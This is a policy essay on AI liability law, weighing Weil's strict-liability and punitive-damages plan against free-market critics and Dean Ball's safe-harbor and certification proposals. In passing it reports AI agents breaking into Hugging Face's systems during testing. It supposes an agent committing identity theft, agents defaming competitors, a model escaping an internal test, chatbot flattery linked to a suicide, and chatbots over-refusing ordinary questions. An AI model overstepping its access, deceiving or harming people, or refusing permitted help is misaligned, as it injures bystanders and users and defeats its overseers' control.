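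In Weil's clinical trial example, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 200 to 1. At nine to one, the $10 million in compensation would support at most $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion he wants. To collect $81 billion at that ratio, plaintiffs would need $9 billion in compensation, and harm on that scale would already be a disaster. Hanson's formula has the same problem, since with F at 3 and four conditions met, the ratio in the example above is 161 to 1.

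These ratios also give developers a reason to dispute the size of the actual harm. Law Journal Newsletters' *An Economist Defends Against Punitive Damages* (2008) recommends this strategy to companies in product liability cases, because courts often compare punitive damages with the plaintiff's economic loss. The closest near misses might do very little actual harm. The Supreme Court may allow higher ratios when an especially bad act causes a small economic loss, but a developer's honest mistake would not qualify.

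*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is probably the hardest case for Weil. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit, because the company has no chance to defend itself against their claims. The jury would also have to guess how many such people there are and how badly they were hurt. A jury may consider the danger to other people when deciding how reprehensible the company's conduct was. It may also consider potential harm, but the Court said this meant potential harm to the plaintiff.

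Nearly all the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on people other than the plaintiff. If a life is worth $10 million, a one in a million chance of extinction is an expected loss of only $10 to each plaintiff, and the remaining billions of dollars are expected losses to everyone else. The Court was discussing people whom cigarettes had already injured, so a plaintiff could argue that the case does not apply to a catastrophe that never happened. But the Court's worry about guesswork seems to apply even more strongly in that situation.

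Weil acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to approve high ratios, but says some precedents support them. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), for example, the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim much more. This supports a high ratio but doesn't help with *Williams*, because the potential loss in *TXO* was the victim's own.

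### What needs a statute

State courts could make some of the changes themselves. Weil thinks they clearly have the power to drop the malice requirement, even in cases of ordinary negligence or strict liability. In the abstract of his article, he writes that judges could also change related rules by treating advanced AI development as abnormally dangerous, taking a broader view of which AI harms are foreseeable, and awarding more for deaths. He thinks judges would probably let experts present a damages formula to a jury, but would be unlikely to make the jury follow it.

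A legislature could make a formula mandatory, announce the new damages before the first accident, and require developers to carry insurance. It could also decide who gets the money. Under Weil's plan, a trial participant with a $100,000 injury would receive $20.1 million. Sharkey (2003), in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, discusses such gains as a windfall for plaintiffs. Weil would have a statute send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, and in a note added in 2024, Hanson said that part of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient."

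A statute might also satisfy one of the Supreme Court's concerns in *Gore*, that companies should have fair notice of how severely a state might punish them. But due process limits bind legislatures as well as courts, so the problem in *Williams* would remain. A legislature might try to avoid it by replacing punitive damages with a civil penalty, payable to the state, for creating a catastrophic risk. But the Constitution also forbids excessive fines, so courts might strike it down. Free-market readers who liked the plan because it relied on private lawsuits might also see little difference between such a penalty and regulation.

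## Free-market critics: ordinary law is enough, and courts are poor regulators

Weil expected liability to appeal to libertarians and Republicans, but free-market institutes have mostly opposed new liability rules for AI. Some of their writers think ordinary tort law works well and AI needs no special version. Others think American courts already do a great deal of damage and want them to play as small a part in AI policy as possible. Writers at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, have held both views. None of the free-market writers below endorses strict liability for AI. The economist Robin Hanson's position is closer to Weil's than any of theirs.

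### Trust in existing law

In November 2023, free-market writers were mainly worried about AI licensing. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, and two senators wanted a new federal body to license AI systems. Then Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, said a "duty of care" might suit AI. Reason magazine welcomed the remark in *Did Chuck Schumer Just Come Out Against Top-Down AI Licensing?* as a sign that he might prefer the courts to a licensing agency.

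An article in Reason quoted Adam Thierer of R Street, who wanted the law to treat algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty" and to respond to actual evidence of harm. He listed remedies that courts can already use, including negligence (which is based on a duty of care), product liability, failure to warn and breach of warranty. The article also cited a 2019 Brookings Institution report by the law professor John Villasenor, who considered products that keep learning after they are sold. When bad data makes such a product dangerous, the company that sold it could be liable if it should have foreseen that the product might receive bad data and change in harmful ways. The company would therefore have a reason to guard against bad data even if no regulation mentioned it.

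Reason conceded that tort law is expensive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform put the cost of the system at $443 billion in 2020, or 2.1% of the American economy. But the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, put the cost of federal regulation at $1.927 trillion, or 8%. This comparison is of little use for AI, because the $443 billion includes compensation paid to injured people and the $1.927 trillion covers federal regulation of every kind. A legislator couldn't use either number to work out what one more negligence case or one more license would cost.

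Almost three years later, Judge Glock (Judge is his first name), the research director of the Manhattan Institute, made a similar case to conservatives. *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (2026), published in the institute's magazine, City Journal, calls the traditional tort system "well equipped" for the job in its subtitle. In remarks quoted in Townhall's *Here’s What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026), Glock said that AI companies should pay for the actual harm they do instead of trying to satisfy a federal regulator. His example was AI companies bringing down a power plant and blacking out much of a city. He described tort law as a way to internalize harms, which is also Weil's economic argument. But Glock relied on the existing system and didn't mention strict liability or punitive damages.

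Glock's examples show how much the existing system leaves out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a summary of his remarks that Townhall reprinted, the break-in would not support a tort case because it caused no actual damages. Weil and Hanson most want to make this kind of near miss expensive. Hanson's formula would charge for it even without damages, but Weil's would not if nobody had an injury to sue over.

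A restaurant that had to close for three days because of the blackout would have a purely economic loss, so it might recover nothing. If Glock wants the company to pay for the whole blackout, existing law would probably have to change.

In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute objected to laws that single out AI. His main target was Colorado's AI Act, which gives organizations a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination when they use AI for important decisions about jobs, loans, housing or medical care. Even an organization that followed all the required steps would get only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which evidence could still overturn.

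Lyons points out that a job candidate rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. If the law is tougher on algorithms, employers will keep relying on supervisors, even though algorithms are easier to test and correct. The cost of audits, lawyers and insurance will also fall hardest on startups and nonprofits. He prefers Utah's approach, which makes clear that a company can't excuse a consumer protection violation by saying an AI did it.

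This is a strong objection to Colorado's law but a weaker one to Weil's plan, because strict liability doesn't require anyone to audit an algorithm for bias. Lyons might even like the test in the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, which is whether the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it. Lyons and Weil disagree about what should happen when no human was careless. Lyons would hold organizations accountable for negligence whether the source is human or machine. But if an AI agent steals people's identities, and neither its user nor its developer was negligent, the victims have nobody to sue under that principle.

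Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes the FAIRR Act in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, which he wrote for The Regulatory Review while Gary Gensler chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the Senate bill, AI providers would be liable when people used their tools to violate securities laws, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Solowey argues that liability should fall on the "least cost avoider," the person or company that can prevent the harm most cheaply. An investment firm has its own compliance staff and knows how it is using the tool. Even an individual investor can usually get legal advice about one planned trade for less than it would cost an AI company to guard against every possible violation.

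Solowey admits that lawsuits might cost less if everyone knew in advance whom to sue. But he expects regulators and plaintiffs to pursue the AI company because it has the most money, so it would regularly pay for what its customers did. He also objects that the bill would treat the company as having the intent that securities fraud normally requires. And he quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks full liability for everything AI systems produce would probably bankrupt their makers.

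Weil accepts much of this when people deliberately misuse AI, and in some of those cases would require only reasonable care from the developer. But Solowey's test seems to favor Weil when an AI agent commits identity theft on its own. The victims could not have prevented it and the user was already being careful, which leaves only the developer to prevent it.

Others object that liability would discourage useful experiments. An article in Reason quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who says that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, exists because researchers were free to release imperfect models and improve them. The magazine argues that the strict liability in the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would have discouraged this kind of work. The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* similarly objects to the "sweeping liability"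 in a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn. AlphaFold is an odd example, though, because its makers would owe no damages under strict liability if it injured nobody. They would have to worry about baseless lawsuits, or about what other people did with the predictions.

The free speech group FIRE expects liability to lead developers to make chatbots refuse practical questions, such as which chemicals to use to clean a bathroom. That seems likely if companies have to pay for every piece of bad advice. FIRE cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Its *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes an earlier case in which two people needed liver transplants after they trusted a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court rejected their suit against the publisher because the threat of liability could stop people from sharing ideas. But FIRE accepts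 that an AI agent that acts in the world may be different from a book, and Weil is mainly concerned with such agents.

Of these writers, Dickinson gives the most general defense of leaving the law alone. He accepts some legal change but thinks it should be "rare, modest, and general," and he compares good law to computer code that programmers can reuse. He would presumably reject strict liability for AI companies alone, because it would not be general. He would let judges adapt existing principles a little at a time, though judges have sometimes changed tort law much faster than that. Because revising rules is slow and legally risky for agencies, they often leave outdated ones in place or issue informal guidance, for which they are less accountable.

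### How judges expanded product liability

Writers who distrust the tort system usually blame changes that judges made in the middle of the 20th century. As Dean Ball recounted in Hyperdimensional in February 2025, people injured by products were in a weak position before those changes. The manufacturer wrote the contract, and the buyer could only accept or refuse it. Negligence was hard to prove, and a court could dismiss the case if the buyer had contributed to the accident in any way.

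Judges and scholars, including Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, Guido Calabresi and William Prosser, wanted to give companies a financial reason to make products safer. Courts relaxed the limits on negligence suits, began to apply strict liability to products, and stopped letting sellers use contracts to avoid liability. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), which Hyperdimensional quotes, Traynor wrote that a seller was strictly liable even though its contract limited what it owed. The reformers expected companies to invest in safety, buy insurance for the remaining risk, and compete in what Ball calls a "race to the top." He finds the same argument, sometimes in the same words, in proposals for AI liability.

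Ball thinks the reform failed. He says medical malpractice premiums rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. Towns that could not afford insurance removed the diving boards from their swimming pools, and many vaccine companies went out of business or left the American market. Lawyers also learned to sue whoever had the most money. If an uninsured driver hit someone, the victim's lawyer might argue that the car company's design had made the crash worse. In Hyperdimensional, Ball cites Peter Huber, who wrote *Liability: The Revolution and Its Consequences* and called the result a casino, in which a few plaintiffs win a great deal and most injured people get nothing.

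R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* quotes the Yale law professor George Priest, who describes an "extraordinary transformation in the law" during the 1960s and 1970s. He says its main effect was to redistribute wealth rather than produce any. He also calls the civil courts the most powerful regulatory institution of the modern state. On this view, choosing tort law over regulation only means choosing the courts as the regulator.

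Ball's main example is Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose covered him in the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury ordered its maker, Monsanto, to pay him $289 million, and appeals reduced the award to $21 million. According to Hyperdimensional, about 154,000 other lawsuits followed and cost the company more than $10 billion, although the Environmental Protection Agency and the World Health Organization considered Roundup an unlikely cause of cancer. Ball asks why a jury should overrule experts. But the experts disagreed more than he suggests, since the World Health Organization's own cancer research agency classified Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

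Ball's history also covers the costs of strict liability much better than its benefits. He concedes that nobody can say how many lives it saved, and without an estimate it is hard to call the whole reform a failure. A reader disputed his claim that strict product liability is unique to the United States, citing Britain's Consumer Protection Act of 1987. Ball replied in the comments on Hyperdimensional that he would be surprised if the British law were as broad as the American one.

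Ball himself corrected a more important mistake in his first essay, which said that manufacturers are strictly liable for defective designs as well as for errors in assembly. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that this was true for several decades. But in 1998, the Third Restatement's volume on product liability advised judges to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence.

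The correction weakens Ball's argument, because the rule he blames for the troubles of the 1970s and 1980s is not quite the one companies face today. But it doesn't help Weil much, since he expects most AI failures to be design failures. After decades of strict liability for designs, the Restatement recommended that judges go back to something like asking whether the design was reasonable.

Most of this history concerns buyers and sellers, who have a contract with each other. In the comments on Hyperdimensional, a reader asked Ball who should pay when a careless AI developer injures a stranger. If the stranger can't sue, she bears the loss, even though the developer could have prevented it much more easily. Ball answered that safety advocates "myopically obsess" over harm to third parties, that contracts can deal with some of it, and that his proposals leave room for tort law. He also predicted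 that if a law covered only catastrophes, lawyers would stretch it to cover ordinary accidents. He wrote that leaving such technical questions to judges and juries is "just no way to run a civilization." His prediction is plausible given how far product liability spread, but it leaves open who should pay the stranger.

Ball's history also poses a problem for writers like Glock and Dickinson. Software companies have mostly avoided tort suits because customers must accept terms of service that disclaim liability, and because careful software development is hard to define. But no statute protects software in general. In Hyperdimensional, Ball mentions lawsuits over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, which he links to gruesome car accidents. Judges could treat AI as they treated cars and appliances without new legislation. Ball therefore considers doing nothing the riskiest choice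 for AI developers, and would rather negotiate a new arrangement that protects them from some lawsuits.

### R Street's case against litigation

The R Street Institute essay on America's "litigation addiction" applies this distrust to AI. It accepts that tort law would be hard to object to if courts were quick and expert and people brought only good cases, but argues that American courts are nothing like this.

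R Street says that tort costs grew by 7% a year between 2016 and 2022, and that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar goes to lawyers and administration. If so, tort law is a very inefficient way to compensate people. It might still be a good way to deter harm, because the defendant pays the whole dollar no matter who receives it. But a company may have to pay its lawyers even when it has done nothing wrong, and more care won't prevent every weak claim.

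The essay argues that weak lawsuits are too easy to bring and good ones too hard. The loser of an American lawsuit doesn't usually pay the winner's legal fees, so a company may settle a bad claim because that is cheaper than winning. Arbitration clauses keep many customers out of court, and the rules on class actions make it hard for people with small losses to sue together. Both complaints can be true, because a legal system could make careful companies pay too much and careless ones too little. That would be a serious problem for Weil's proposal, which depends on a company's payments rising and falling with the harm it does.

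R Street also argues that courts are too slow. Lawyers could spend years demanding internal documents, arguing about causation and appealing in several states. By the time a court explained what an AI company should have done, nobody would be using that kind of system. Wilf-Townsend (2026), who wants more control over AI companies, also says in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that courts are too slow for the pace of AI and that delay is already affecting outcomes.

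Delay does the most damage when companies are waiting for judges to define reasonable care. Under a strict liability statute, a company would know from the first day that it had to pay for the harm it caused, so it could take precautions before anyone sued. But it might still care less about damages due in ten years, particularly if its managers expected to have left by then.

Another concern in the essay is who would be responsible when several companies have worked on the same system. None of them can easily predict what share of the damages a court would make it pay. R Street expects this uncertainty to lead to defensive designs and higher insurance costs. The Rhode Island bill is meant to settle the question in advance. As Weil explains, the developer would pay if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen it. This is clearer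 than leaving everything to the courts, but the companies could still spend years arguing about what the others should have foreseen.

Like Lyons, R Street thinks all this favors large companies, which can afford more lawyers. That is probably true of legal fees but less clearly true of damages. A startup with $5 million can't pay a $500 million award, so the prospect of one may worry it less than it worries Google. Requiring every developer to buy insurance would correct this but also make it more expensive to start a company.

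R Street also argues that legal uncertainty limits liberty. If developers can't find out what counts as responsible until a court rules years later, they must either avoid whole areas of research or accept a legal risk they can't measure. R Street expects many to choose safe, mediocre products. It criticizes the AI LEAD Act for holding developers to open-ended standards, and suggests that people who would welcome slower progress are those who don't need the better medicine and education that AI promises.

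This argument works better against negligence, the rule Thierer and Glock would keep, than against strict liability. A developer facing a negligence suit has to guess what a jury will consider reasonable. A strictly liable developer only has to estimate how much harm it will do, because it pays whether or not it acted reasonably. Weil's punitive damages would bring the uncertainty back, though, because few companies could plan around a jury's estimate of the chance of human extinction.

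R Street does not want to abolish liability. It says some is necessary when defective systems cause tangible injuries. But it would rely more on other methods:

- disclosure and testing requirements that increase with the stakes
- supervised trials of new products
- standards and certification developed by industry
- faster ways to settle common disputes
- existing laws on contracts, property, civil rights and consumer protection

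Courts would mostly enforce standards that others had written. The essay offers the internet as a model. In 1996, Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users posted, and a year later the Clinton administration called for minimal government involvement in online commerce. R Street gives these policies much of the credit for a digital economy now worth $4.9 trillion. However, the protection for websites covered other people's speech, which does not include identity theft by an AI agent.

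Surprisingly, the list includes testing and disclosure requirements but doesn't name negligence or product liability. Testing and disclosure requirements are rules set in advance, even if light ones, while negligence and product liability are two of the remedies Thierer recommended in 2023 as an alternative to licensing. The essay does say that companies should answer for product defects, so the two positions overlap. But Thierer treated lawsuits as a reason not to regulate, whereas the essay treats them as another kind of regulation.

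### Whether state liability laws would form a patchwork

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, says in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that a company can't easily make a different AI model for each state. If many states pass their own laws, a company selling one model nationwide will need lawyers to check it against all of them. Small companies, unlike large ones, may not have the staff for this. Frazier also doubts that judges and state officials know enough about AI, and worries that companies would produce paperwork instead of making their models safer. He wants Congress to prevent the states from creating fifty different regulatory systems.

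Lawmakers in 44 states and the District of Columbia had introduced more than 800 AI bills by late March 2026, after more than 1,000 in 2025, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* warns that inconsistent state laws would raise costs and keep new companies out. In the R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*, Thierer predicted a "crazy-quilt" of state rules on chatbots alone.

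Weil replied to Frazier eight days later. He argued that the basic rules of negligence are already much the same in every state, and that strict liability has "no compliance component" that could differ from state to state, because a company pays for the harm it causes instead of filing reports or passing tests. On expertise, he replied that the government's ignorance is one of his reasons for preferring liability to rules.

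The reply answers some of Frazier's examples well. New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, would require developers to write safety protocols. A California bill, SB 813, would protect developers who met third-party standards. Different states could easily impose conflicting versions of rules like these on a company, but they couldn't give it conflicting instructions if they only required it to pay for harm.

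But states can still disagree about who pays, for which models and injuries, and how much. Frazier notes that the Rhode Island bill covers only certain models and only injuries to people who were not using them. The bill also addresses torts that require intent, which many people doubt an AI system can have. If a jury would infer intent from a human's conduct, the bill would let it infer the same about an AI system unless the developer proved otherwise. Frazier thinks this presumption makes it significantly easier for plaintiffs to win. If another state left it out, the same accident would produce an award in one state and nothing in the other.

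These differences would affect the safety of companies' products. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $6 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, half of it in states with strict liability. In the other states, victims would have to prove negligence and would probably fail. The measure reduces the developer's expected payments by only $5 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. It would if every state had strict liability. Weil's claim that strict liability gives a company the same incentive everywhere is true only where states have adopted it.

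Enlarged punitive damages would create a larger problem, because courts in different states could make a developer pay twice for the same risk. In Weil's clinical trial example, 100 injured patients share $2 billion for a catastrophe that might have happened. Suppose 60 of them live in one state and 40 in another. If courts in both states divide the money among all 100 patients, the developer pays $1.2 billion in the first state and $800 million in the second. But if each court counts only its own state's patients, each group gets the full $2 billion and the developer pays $4 billion in total. To prevent this, states would have to agree on the method, or Congress would have to choose one.

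Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. That is a compliance rule, and it could vary by state, with one demanding $1 billion of coverage and another $10 billion. So his reply holds for plain strict liability but not for his whole plan. He accepts some of this, writing that there is an argument for federal liability rules, partly because Congress could coordinate them with insurance and testing requirements. He objects to blocking state laws before Congress has replaced them, because victims would then have neither state nor federal rules to rely on.

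Free-market writers who object to a patchwork of state AI rules also have to explain why they accept tort law, which already varies across the fifty states. If those variations are tolerable for cars and medicines, differences in liability alone are a weak reason to treat AI separately. The objection is stronger against fifty sets of requirements for audits and safety protocols.

### Which critics discuss catastrophe

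Most of these critics never consider a disaster too large for a company to pay for. Lyons writes about discrimination, Solowey about securities fraud, and R Street about chatbots, self-driving cars and asbestos. Frazier mentions mass casualties, but only to explain what New York's bill covers. Glock's largest example is the blackout.

This gap matters because several of the critics' arguments assume harm of an ordinary size. Existing law can compensate a rejected job applicant, but it can't compensate a million dead people. Informed customers can abandon a company whose product keeps failing, but they may not get the chance if the first serious failure is a catastrophe, and the victims may never have been customers. The critics could reply that such disasters are too unlikely to shape policy, but they would need to defend that claim.

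Ball is the exception. In Hyperdimensional, he says his favored system of contracts would not suit a disaster such as an accidental pandemic caused by a drug company's research with an AI scientist. But he doesn't think tort law would work either. He cites empirical evidence and theoretical arguments that liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent extreme risks. The possible costs are so large, he says, that managers tend to avoid thinking about them. He also points out that nobody has good numerical models of catastrophic AI risk, which would make Weil's damages very difficult to calculate. For these risks, he suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards written narrowly for catastrophes.

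Ball made the same point in the comments on Hyperdimensional, saying that people simply assume negligence law will make companies take precautions. The reader who had asked him about injured strangers still thought making companies pay was one of society's better tools, but was "somewhat skeptical" that negligence does much to control the most extreme risks.

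## Contracts and private certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball expects AI developers to face lawsuits whether or not legislatures act. He thinks they should accept new obligations in return for a safe harbor, which protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. California's SB 813, Illinois's SB 3444 and the federal RISE Act contain versions of this exchange. Ball proposed two of his own in early 2025, one based on contracts and the other on private certification.

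In February 2025, he wrote in Hyperdimensional that the law protects many innovative American technologies from tort suits, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and cell towers. Software has done well without such protection, but he doubted that would last. Apple had paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over software that managed iPhone batteries. California's SB 1047, which would have made AI developers liable for negligence, had nearly become law, and broader negligence bills were advancing in other states with much less protest.

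Ball saw three options for developers: defend the status quo, compromise, or build a new system. Defending the status quo meant fighting bills in Congress and fifty state legislatures, and developers might still lose in court.

One compromise would be a central regulator, either an agency like the Food and Drug Administration or a private body like FINRA, which oversees securities brokers. Developers would follow its standards and receive full protection from liability or firm limits on it. Alternatively, companies or a standards body could list best practices, and any company that followed them would be safe from suits. A startup with a better idea could ignore the list and rely on its insurance. Ball found both compromises plausible, but he worried about political pressure on a regulator and expected the definitions in a best-practices law to erode.

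### Contracts that AI systems negotiate

Under Ball's new system, if a florist wanted an AI agent for routine office work, the AI company's own systems would estimate what could go wrong and offer terms. Because the risk is low, the company might promise to cover millions of dollars of losses beyond what the florist's insurance would pay. A hospital would get less generous terms. Each customer could use its own AI system to review the offer and bargain, so the two sides could agree quickly. The contract could also set aside money for bystanders. Companies that took part would be shielded from tort claims.

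Cloud computing companies already cover some customers' losses from low-risk uses. Under the proposed contracts, customers would know in advance what compensation they would receive, rather than depending on a jury's decision. Lawmakers could require minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies, and Ball would probably make developers publish basic facts about their models so that customers could judge the risks. He told a reader that the system would need a statute.

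Ball did not expect these contracts alone to cover catastrophic risks, but people who had not signed a contract might still lose their right to sue if the shield from lawsuits were broad.

### The stranger who never signed

In the comments on Hyperdimensional, the reader who asked Ball about injured strangers (another commenter calls this reader Cullen) raised this problem. A bystander doesn't have to sign a contract with an AI company, and the terms she would accept depend on what she could win in court without one. If tort law gives her nothing, the company has little reason to offer her anything. Cullen also argued that leaving the loss with the victim is a policy choice, and that the high cost of lawsuits doesn't justify it, since that cost probably hurts the victim more than the developer. Cullen would try to make lawsuits cheaper.

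Ball answered that he wasn't sure they disagreed. His point that contracts can coexist with tort law holds when a contract adds to the victim's rights. For example, a homeowner can require her builder to carry insurance that pays the neighbors, who can still sue if it doesn't cover their losses.

A liability shield could take away a bystander's right to sue. Suppose a hospital and an AI company set aside $1 million for bystanders, and the AI agent's mistake costs a stranger $5 million. If the shield covers her claim, she cannot recover the other $4 million because of an agreement she never saw, between two parties who had good reason to keep the fund small. Lawmakers could require a larger fund, but then they would mostly be the ones deciding how much compensation strangers deserve.

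Cullen also objected to the best-practices compromise. Under current law, a company can tell the jury that it followed industry standards, but the jury may decide that those standards were too low. Ball's safe harbor would move that decision from the jury to companies with money at stake. Cullen thought a version with public oversight looked much better.

### Certification by private bodies

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, set out such a version that April. It covers the few companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and it would work in five steps:

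1. A legislature, ideally Congress, creates a commission. Its members include officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with outside experts whom Congress and the president appoint.
2. The commission licenses several private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
3. Each body publishes safety and security standards. A developer may sign up with any of them, or with none.
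4. The body certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year. A certified developer is safe from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models.
5. The commission regularly audits the bodies and decides whether to renew their licenses.

The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. Ball wants the certifying bodies to compete on cost and method, and expects some to use AI agents to monitor developers. The commission could not write its own broad rules. A developer that disliked all the certifying bodies could stay under ordinary tort law, so the system would have to compete with the courts.

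Ball limits the protection to misuse because he sees AI as a basic technology, like electricity or the telephone. A power company may have to pay if its neglected lines start a fire, but people can't sue it over a criminal's use of electricity. In a companion essay in Hyperdimensional, he imagines a failing business that tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, and a few of them defame competitors. A startup built the agents, and a larger company trained the underlying model. Ball expects the competitors to sue the larger company because it has the most money.

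The comparison with telephones is limited because the sales agent composes the defamation itself, whereas a telephone only carries a fraudster's words. Ball also notes that many of the older industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. He accepts that protecting AI developers from lawsuits and doing nothing else would probably be unwise, so he adds private certification.

A certified developer would still be liable for harm that occurred during its own use of its models. If a model escaped from an internal test and started defrauding people, the victims could sue the developer. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would also still apply.

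The outcome is less clear in Weil's example of the AI agent that turns to identity theft. The user did nothing wrong, so this doesn't look like misuse, and the victims could presumably sue the developer. If so, Ball and Weil disagree less than they seem to, because Weil wants strict liability mainly for cases like this. But a developer would have a strong incentive to describe a careless instruction as misuse. In the sales example, courts would have to decide whether telling the agent to "be more aggressive" is misuse.

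### How a developer would lose its protection

The safe harbor would not apply to a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could also withdraw protection from a developer that broke its standards.

Developers might all choose the most lenient body. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke the license of a body that acted negligently, for example by ignoring violations. Every developer it had certified would then lose protection. A careful company would therefore avoid a lax body, because another client's disaster could expose it to lawsuits.

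Some invented numbers show when this would work. Suppose a careful company saves $2 million a year by using a lax certification body, but would lose $500 million if it lost its protection. If there is a 1% chance each year that the body loses its license over another client's disaster, the company's expected loss is $5 million a year, and it should choose a stricter body. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $500,000, and the lax body is cheaper overall. The penalty is therefore weakest against very rare disasters, including the catastrophes at issue here.

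The commission might also hesitate to revoke a body's license. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt and wants the commission to save it for serious misconduct. But if most leading developers had chosen the same body, revoking its license would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

The bodies would also need experts, many of whom would come from AI companies and might own shares in them. Ball suggests making them sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting how many staff come from the industry.

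### What the safe harbor does to the largest risks

Ball prefers a complete safe harbor for misuse because it gives developers the strongest reason to join. He also suggests a version that applies only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or some number of deaths. Above the threshold, the protection could either disappear or become a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove.

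Suppose a developer could pay at most $20 billion, and victims of misuse would win any lawsuit the law let them bring. The table shows what the developer would pay, assuming its protection from lawsuits disappears above the threshold.

| Harm from misuse | No safe harbor | Complete safe harbor | Safe harbor up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $0 | $5 billion |
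| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion |

The complete safe harbor weakens the incentive to take precautions most in the middle row. Suppose a $10 million precaution would reduce the chance of the $5 billion harm from 2% to 1%. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, so a developer without protection would pay for it. A certified developer would save nothing in damages by doing so, and might pay for it only if its private body required it. The body's standards would have to replace all of the incentive that liability used to provide. Weil's complaint about regulation applies here too, because a company can satisfy an evaluator without solving the underlying problem.

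In the $1 trillion catastrophe, the safe harbor deprives victims of at most $20 billion in compensation, because the developer could have paid only 2% of the damage. But the possibility of losing that $20 billion might have made the developer more careful.

The version with a threshold avoids most of this and seems clearly better for catastrophic risk. It would still interfere with Weil's plan, which depends on lawsuits over smaller accidents. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon that sickened only ten people, a certified developer might owe nothing, even though the next attempt could kill millions. Ball also points out that someone would have to estimate the damage first to determine whether the victims could sue.

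None of these versions protects a developer from lawsuits if its own model escapes its control during internal use, so tort law would apply to that kind of catastrophe just as it does now.

Another problem is that the most dangerous developers might not join. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht likes the general idea but doubts it would appeal to a company that believed it was about to transform the world, because such a company would hardly worry about being sued afterward. He calls these edge cases, but thinks they include many of the ways AI could go very wrong. A government could act before such a system was released, whereas the private bodies would have little authority to stop it. He also fears that if private bodies did the everyday work, the government would lose the ability to step in.

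The same argument counts against Weil, because a company that doesn't fear lawsuits won't fear punitive damages either. Another of Leicht's objections applies only to Ball. His proposal depends on developers fearing tort law enough to accept audits in exchange for protection from it. If legislators made verdicts fairer and more predictable, fewer developers would sign up, so supporters of certification would have a reason not to reform a legal system that Ball himself compares to a casino.

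### Ball's change of heart

Later in 2025, Ball became much friendlier to the courts. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, Ball called the lawsuit an example of the tort system "working as designed." One of the main issues in the case was the model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. Ball noted that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the best-known state bills mentioned this risk, although their drafters had worked very hard to imagine others. He concluded that lawsuits over real injuries help a society discover which rules it needs. He stood by his earlier criticisms of tort law but wanted legislation to guide judges rather than act as a liability shield.

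In October, Ball drafted a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which states that tort law is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to AI. It would have courts consider how the developer distributed the model and who had both the practical ability and the legal authority to control it when the harm occurred. But it creates no new defense for developers. The largest developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and for three years states could not impose new duties on developers in four areas, including discrimination and mental health.

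This reversed his earlier view. In February he had called relying on existing law the riskiest choice for developers, and in April he called tort law "ill-suited" to frontier AI development. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he described a "change of heart regarding the common law," which he expected to serve the country well for at least the next few years. He still thought a healthy AI industry might eventually require profound changes to it.

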